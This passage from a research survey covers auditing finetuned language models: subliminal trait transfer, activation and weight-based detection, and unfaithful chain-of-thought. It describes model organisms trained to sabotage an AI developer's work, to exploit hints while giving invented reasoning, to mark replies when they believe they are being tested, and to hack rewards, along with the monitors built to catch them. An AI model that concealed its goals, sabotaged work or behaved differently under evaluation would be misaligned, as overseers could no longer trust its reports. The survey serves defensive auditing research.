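Cloud told IBM that the effect occurs only when teacher and student come from the same base model, but later work found some transfer between different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Llama and a Qwen student on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from 0 in 1,000 before training, while the Qwen student named them in 57% to 80%. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models than within the same one.

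That should somewhat reassure developers who finetune on another company's traces, as when a Llama model learns from DeepSeek R1. But results from number lists may be a poor guide to reasoning traces, which are mostly ordinary language. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites one study in which hidden influence through ordinary language crossed between model families, and another in which it crossed more readily than influence through numbers did. The risk is presumably greatest when a company trains a new model on traces from an older model with the same base, which is also when the theorem comes closest to applying.

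### Auditing the data or auditing the model

Reading the owl lover's solutions more carefully wouldn't have helped, because they are correct school maths. In some kinds of training, there is no teacher's text to read. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), the student wrote its own responses while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability of each token. The student still became misaligned, and more so than a student finetuned on the teacher's text. Changing the data while keeping the same teacher, for example by switching to maths problems, changed how much misalignment the student inherited. Which tasks the misalignment affected most depended on the teacher. An auditor may therefore learn more from identifying the teacher than from reading its text.

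An auditor can also examine the data with automated methods. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) compared a biased teacher's filtered text with the original model's text for the same prompts. A classifier that used only word counts told the two apart perfectly, partly because the teacher's plans were about 9 to 14 words long and the original model's were about 65. This result shows that the texts differ, but not what a student will learn from them. The teacher's filtered text chose less drastic actions than the original model's, so an auditor might have expected a more cautious student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) goes further with SALVE, a method that recovers prompts that can detect these effects before anyone trains a student on the dataset.

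The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) can detect a trait without access to the finetuning data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues applied it to a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats through finetuning only on numbers. The top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when steered, the model answered a request for a barista joke with "a cozy cat coffee". The auditing agent identified the preference without prompting the model. However, the researchers tested only this one model, which they chose because no other open model had reliably acquired its preference.

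Nobody seems to have run ADL on a student trained on reasoning traces. The trait could well be harder to detect there than in a student trained on lists of numbers. Those lists contain no words to compete with "cat", whereas maths traces would probably add mathematical vocabulary and phrases like "let me check" to the average difference. ADL also uses the first few tokens of web pages, while the students trained by Egan and colleagues showed their preference mainly when they reasoned.

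The closest thing to such an audit is the weight-based method that Egan and colleagues developed, called STIFLE. It needs several datasets by the same teacher, each used to finetune a separate copy of the same model. The idea is that the teacher's trait changes every copy in much the same way, while skills such as maths change some copies far more than others. STIFLE looks for the consistent part by computing

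$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Here Δ̄ is the average weight change, and *S* measures how much the changes vary between copies. In the simplest case, the formula divides the average change along each direction by its variance. For example, a maths skill with an average change of 10 and a variance of 25 would score 0.4, while a trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 would score 100.

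The researchers tested this on ten kinds of data, including both sets of traces. For each student, they computed the direction from the other nine and removed some or all of it from the student's weight change. The preference went away and the student's performance on its task held up. Subtracting the direction several times over made students mention their animal even in reply to questions such as "What is the capital of France?", which would tell an auditor what the trait was. (It's odd that this works, because subtracting that much reverses the direction instead of strengthening it.)

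The weights of students trained on reasoning traces contain a trait that their data doesn't show, and an auditor can recover it without knowing what to look for. But an auditor usually has only one finetuned model, without nine others from the same teacher. All the students also started from the same Qwen model and were trained with rank-8 LoRA.

An ADL test would take fairly little work by comparison. Researchers could train one student on maths traces from an owl-loving teacher and another on traces from a neutral teacher, then use ADL to compare each student with the original model. They could also compare the two students directly, which would mostly cancel out the effects of the maths and the reasoning style. If "owl" appeared only in this last comparison, the trait would be detectable in principle but obscured by everything else the student had learned from the traces, and an auditor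 without the neutral student would probably miss it.

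## Whether a reasoning model's trace reveals what it learned

An auditor can also read a reasoning model's trace, which might contain an explicit description of the learned behaviour even if the model's activations and output probabilities reveal little about the finetuning. Traces seem most informative when the model needs the reasoning to reach its answer, so they are most useful for the multi-step skills that auditors tend to miss when they average activations. They are much less reliable for simple rules. In one experiment, a model followed a learned rule about 99.5% of the time but never gave it as a reason.

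### Loan decisions based on nationality

*Do models say what they learn?* describes that experiment, in which researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to assess applications for a $5,000 loan. Each application gave the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. Expenses were usually within $2,000 of income, so most applicants looked borderline. The model had to write out its reasoning and then recommend "approve" or "reject".

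The model was trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the reward came from matching a hidden label, which was "approve" for every Canadian and "reject" for every American. The rest came from using the right format, so the reward never depended on the reasons the model gave.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on nearly all of 2,000 new applications. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, barely more than the 42.8% before training, and mostly where the model recapped the application.

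The rest of the reasoning changed with the applicant's nationality. The researchers gave the model two applications, identical except for nationality, from a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model's reasoning described the shortfall as a minor concern for the Canadian but cited a high risk of default for the American.

To check whether the model used this reasoning, the researchers took 1,200 responses whose traces didn't mention nationality. They switched the nationality in the application, kept the old trace and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. So nationality affected the decision mostly by changing what the model wrote about the applicant's finances.

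Each of these traces looks like an ordinary judgement about income when read alone, but an auditor who compares a matched pair sees the same $1,090 treated as trivial for one man and alarming for the other. An auditor can therefore use traces to find a rule that isn't written in any of them, provided they vary the right detail.

The researchers also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. These results are less certain, because it's hard to tell whether a trace uses a fact or only mentions it. The model learned nearly all the rules but rarely gave the deciding attribute as a reason, except when the rule was to approve people with positive net income. Training tended to make the model cite an attribute more often if citing it had correlated with correct answers before training, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. This makes sense because reinforcement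 learning can only strengthen what a model already writes some of the time.

Finetuning on traces could have a different result, because the model copies the reasons the traces contain. If the traces included "the applicant is Canadian, so approve", the finetuned model would presumably write the same.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tested the influence of a trace by changing activations instead of text. They ran a small model on a question with a written trace and again without one. They then repeated the run with the trace, but replaced the activations at the trace's tokens with those from the run without it. If the model relies on the trace, this should make a fixed reference answer less likely.

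Almost any replacement disturbs a model somewhat, so the researchers also replaced activations at an equal number of random tokens outside the trace. They combined the two drops in the answer's log-probability into one score:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{trace}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{trace}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

If replacing the trace lowers the log-probability by 0.9 and the random replacement lowers it by 0.1, the score is 0.8. If both lower it equally, the score is 0, which means the trace had no special influence.

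Both factual questions scored 0. Three arithmetic problems scored between 0 and 0.13, and three logic problems scored 0, 0.37 and 0.56. A low average could still include a strong effect in a few layers. In two of the arithmetic problems and two of the logic problems, the score reached 1 for some range of layers.

This is thin evidence, since it comes from eight prompts and a model with half a billion parameters. The model also gave even the most likely reference answer a probability of only about 1 in 220,000, so the test measures changes in answers that the model would almost never write word for word. And a factual question may not need a trace. If a model can already name the capital of France, its reasoning can be unnecessary without hiding anything.

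A trace can also strongly influence a model's decisions and still be incomplete. The loan model's decisions mostly depended on its traces, but those traces left out the real reason. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* reports that linear directions in the middle-to-late layers of reasoning models partly encode whether a trace is faithful. Auditors might eventually use such directions to decide which traces to trust.

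### Behaviours that do appear in traces

Models disclose more in their traces when they can't do the task without writing something down. A model can follow a hint in the prompt such as "the answer is B" without mentioning it, but if the hint gives the answer as a calculation, the model usually has to work through it in the trace. Emmons and colleagues described this effect, and Dhoot replicated it in eleven models.

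The loan rule is like the first hint, because going from "Canadian" to "approve" takes no intermediate steps. A habit of solving each problem by two methods and comparing the results is more like the second hint, since a model could hardly do that without writing out both solutions. An auditor could spot the habit by reading a few traces, but the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) would probably miss it because it samples only the openings of texts.

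The kind of training may matter too. Dhoot put wrong answers in the metadata of 100 exam questions and tested the OLMo-3 model after each stage of its training. Among responses that followed the wrong answer, the share whose traces hid its influence was lowest after supervised finetuning, at 43%. It rose above 50% after training on preferences between answers and barely changed after reinforcement learning. The test covered only one model, and relying on a hint in the prompt differs from having learned a behaviour. But the result gives no reason to think that supervised finetuning makes traces especially likely to hide what influenced an answer.

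Traces can also disclose a behaviour that a model learned from bare answers. For *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions. The training data contained no reasoning, and the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning only afterwards. They then counted how often a trace that led to the biased answer explicitly used the bias:

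| Learned bias | Models | Traces that state the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Lower doses for Asian patients | 61 | 79% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis diagnoses for women | 59 | 44% |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 43 | 9% |

An auditing agent that could only question the models did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. Its grades correlated at 0.79 with how often the bias appeared explicitly in a model's traces, though other differences between the three biases probably account for some of this correlation.

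ADL, an activation audit, revealed almost nothing about these models. When the training data included no ordinary chat, at most about 1% of the tokens ADL produced were related to the bias. So the traces revealed what ADL missed, at least for race and to some extent for gender.

It isn't clear why race came up so often when the loan model never cited nationality. One trace justified a low dose by saying that genetic differences might affect the patient's metabolism, and perhaps there was no equally respectable reason for rejecting Americans. But that wouldn't explain why those traces hardly ever used age, which is an obvious factor in choosing a treatment.

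The most dramatic disclosure comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a test of Anthropic's own audits. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and kept two harmless versions for comparison. The training transcripts came from a model that had instructions to sabotage and planned its actions in a scratchpad. The researchers deleted the instructions and the scratchpad before training.

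A human auditor working with an automated agent correctly classified all five models within two hours. In one transcript, a saboteur considering an unauthorised request referred in its thinking to "my actual hidden goal". That model's training had included documents describing the sabotage, so it may have learned to state the goal from them. But another saboteur, trained without such documents, completed the phrase "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert vulnerabilities. It could apparently state its goal even though the researchers had tried to keep explicit statements of that goal out of its training data.

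Treutlein and colleagues didn't train these models to conceal anything, and they warn that such statements might occur only in models trained as these were. The audit probably didn't depend on these statements, because the auditor also found openly destructive actions by all three saboteurs. The automated agent flagged only one saboteur on its own. It produced about 2,100 transcripts and usually marked the incriminating ones correctly, but the evidence against the other two saboteurs was lost in its overall summary.

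In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled test of how written explanations affect auditing. They finetuned 720 models to follow hidden decision rules. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some learned to give a false explanation, and others learned no explanation. In one scenario, the model recommends whether to buy a car, based on details such as its price and horsepower. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

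When the explanations were true, questioning the model worked at least as well as any tool that used its internals. When they were false or missing, gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input affects the output, raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens did not reliably help. So training a model to give reasons can help an auditor a lot, but only if the reasons are true.

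Wang and colleagues also ran ADL on some of the car-buying models. On average, only about 1% of the tokens were relevant to the rule, whether the training data had true explanations, false ones or none. This is almost the comparison needed to test the claim, and it shows no sign that explanations hide a finetune. But the training data added an explanation to each answer instead of having the model reason towards the answer, and the score without explanations was already too close to zero to fall much further.

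### Finetuning that removes the trace

An auditor can also learn something from a missing trace. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, the four reasoning models learned from chemistry questions whose answers came with a short explanation but no separate trace. The researchers counted a trace as valid if it was complete, wasn't empty and could be separated from the answer. With each model's default format for such data, these were the shares of valid traces after finetuning:

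| Model | Chemistry | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 60% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 0% | 58% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | About 100% |
| Olmo-3-7B | About 60% | 45% |

Comparing replies from the original and finetuned models would reveal the change immediately, but measuring accuracy alone wouldn't, because Qwen and Nemotron got better at chemistry, reaching 50% to 57% accuracy, while their traces disappeared.

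The subjects in which traces go missing may reveal the subject of the finetuning data. Three of the four models lost more traces in chemistry than in maths, and when the researchers finetuned Qwen on maths or code instead, it often lost the most traces in the subject it was trained on. An auditor could therefore ask questions on many subjects and look for the one where the most traces are missing, though this won't always work, and Olmo is an exception.

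The researchers also finetuned the models on the same questions with traces written by GPT-5-mini. This preserved most of the reasoning in three models, and Llama's share of valid traces stayed near 100% on every test. So when the reference model already reasons, trace finetuning can remove a clue that plain finetuning leaves behind. The claim that trace finetuning makes changes harder to detect is right in this limited sense, but not because the changes are more diffuse. A model that still writes traces can also still disclose things in them, which helps an auditor.

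Finetuning on a teacher's traces doesn't always preserve a model's reasoning. Olmo did worse with them, and its share of valid traces fell to 24% in chemistry and 22% in maths. A plain finetune can keep much of a model's reasoning if the developer leaves the empty trace out of the loss. The study didn't test whether the surviving traces influenced the answers.

### Reading activations while the model reasons

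If the trace omits the behaviour, an auditor can still examine the model's activations at positions that ADL never samples. Several groups tried this in 2026, with mixed results.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to exploit answer hints in multiple-choice questions. The model got 98% of the questions right with hints and 38% without, but its traces never mentioned the hints and gave invented reasoning instead.

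The researchers examined the finetuned Gemma model with transcoders, networks that approximate a model's internal computations using features that people can try to interpret. These transcoders were trained on the original Gemma, so where they failed to reproduce the finetuned model's activations, the finetuning had presumably added something new. The new computation was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features that were never active in the original model were active in the finetuned model on every prompt tested.

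The transcoders therefore showed that the model had changed, and roughly where. They couldn't distinguish the use of hints from harmless format changes, because only about a tenth of the signal was specific to hints. Singhal and Kumar also found that the reconstruction errors for correct and wrong hints correlated at 0.971, which they take as proof that the model conceals hints in the same way whatever their content. But a format change that affected every response would also produce a high correlation, so this result proves less than they suggest.

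Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied a behavior that varies from prompt to prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it believed it was being tested, but not to discuss this in its trace. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of replies to one set of exam questions and 14.8% of replies to ordinary users' messages. When the model was told in the prompt that the conversation wasn't a test, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of replies on every dataset.

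The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations at 11 positions in the prompt, trace and reply. They used linear probes (simple classifiers), activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it tends to make the model produce later. All the tools came from the original Qwen, so none had learned what the symbol meant.

The tools worked best just before the reasoning began, where the best version of each had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four datasets (0.5 is chance). These scores are slightly inflated because the best versions were picked by their results on the same datasets. Further into the trace, most of the probes' scores fell close to chance, though some probes still reached about 0.70 on one dataset.

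Reading activations later in a response therefore doesn't necessarily reveal more. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also got their most informative activation differences from positions before the user's prompt. The best position may depend on what the auditor is looking for. A constant shift is present from the start, and a model can recognise an exam question as soon as it has read it, but a habit of rechecking surprising results can't show until there is a result to recheck.

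Some signals do grow as a model reasons. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) finetuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They trained a classifier to distinguish these models' activations from those of copies finetuned on ordinary instructions, and applied it to every token as the models reasoned.

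The classifier was trained only on the two extremes, but its score also rose with the share of reward hacking in mixed datasets. In Llama, the score was highest early in the trace and then declined. In Qwen, it rose towards the end, and in Falcon the timing depended on the mixture. An auditor who read only the first few tokens of Qwen's trace would probably get a weaker signal than one who read to the end.

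This is encouraging, but the classifier needs an example of a model already known to hack rewards. It also learned to distinguish two datasets that differ in many ways, so it may partly detect their style. The models tested were ordinary chat models prompted to reason, not models finetuned on traces.

The medical models are a more realistic test, because the auditor didn't know which bias to look for. Wang and colleagues gave their agent readings from a Jacobian lens or a sparse autoencoder, taken over both the question and the response. Both tools helped it find the race bias. In one audit, the lens produced "minimal" and "smaller" alongside "dosage". The agent's grade rose from 3.44 to 4.44 out of 5 because it could now report that the model's doses were too low.

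The two internal tools were least useful for the age bias, which the traces rarely mentioned. Neither tool helped, and steering the model towards honesty lowered the average grade on those audits by 0.21. In one case, the steered model invented a lithium prescription, and in one attempt the agent spent its whole budget on that false lead without testing the effect of the patient's age.

None of these studies adapted ADL to take the average of activation differences at comparable steps of written reasoning. The age-biased models would be a good place to start. If the average difference at the point where the model chooses a treatment produced words like "young", the activations would contain information about age that 91% of the traces left out.
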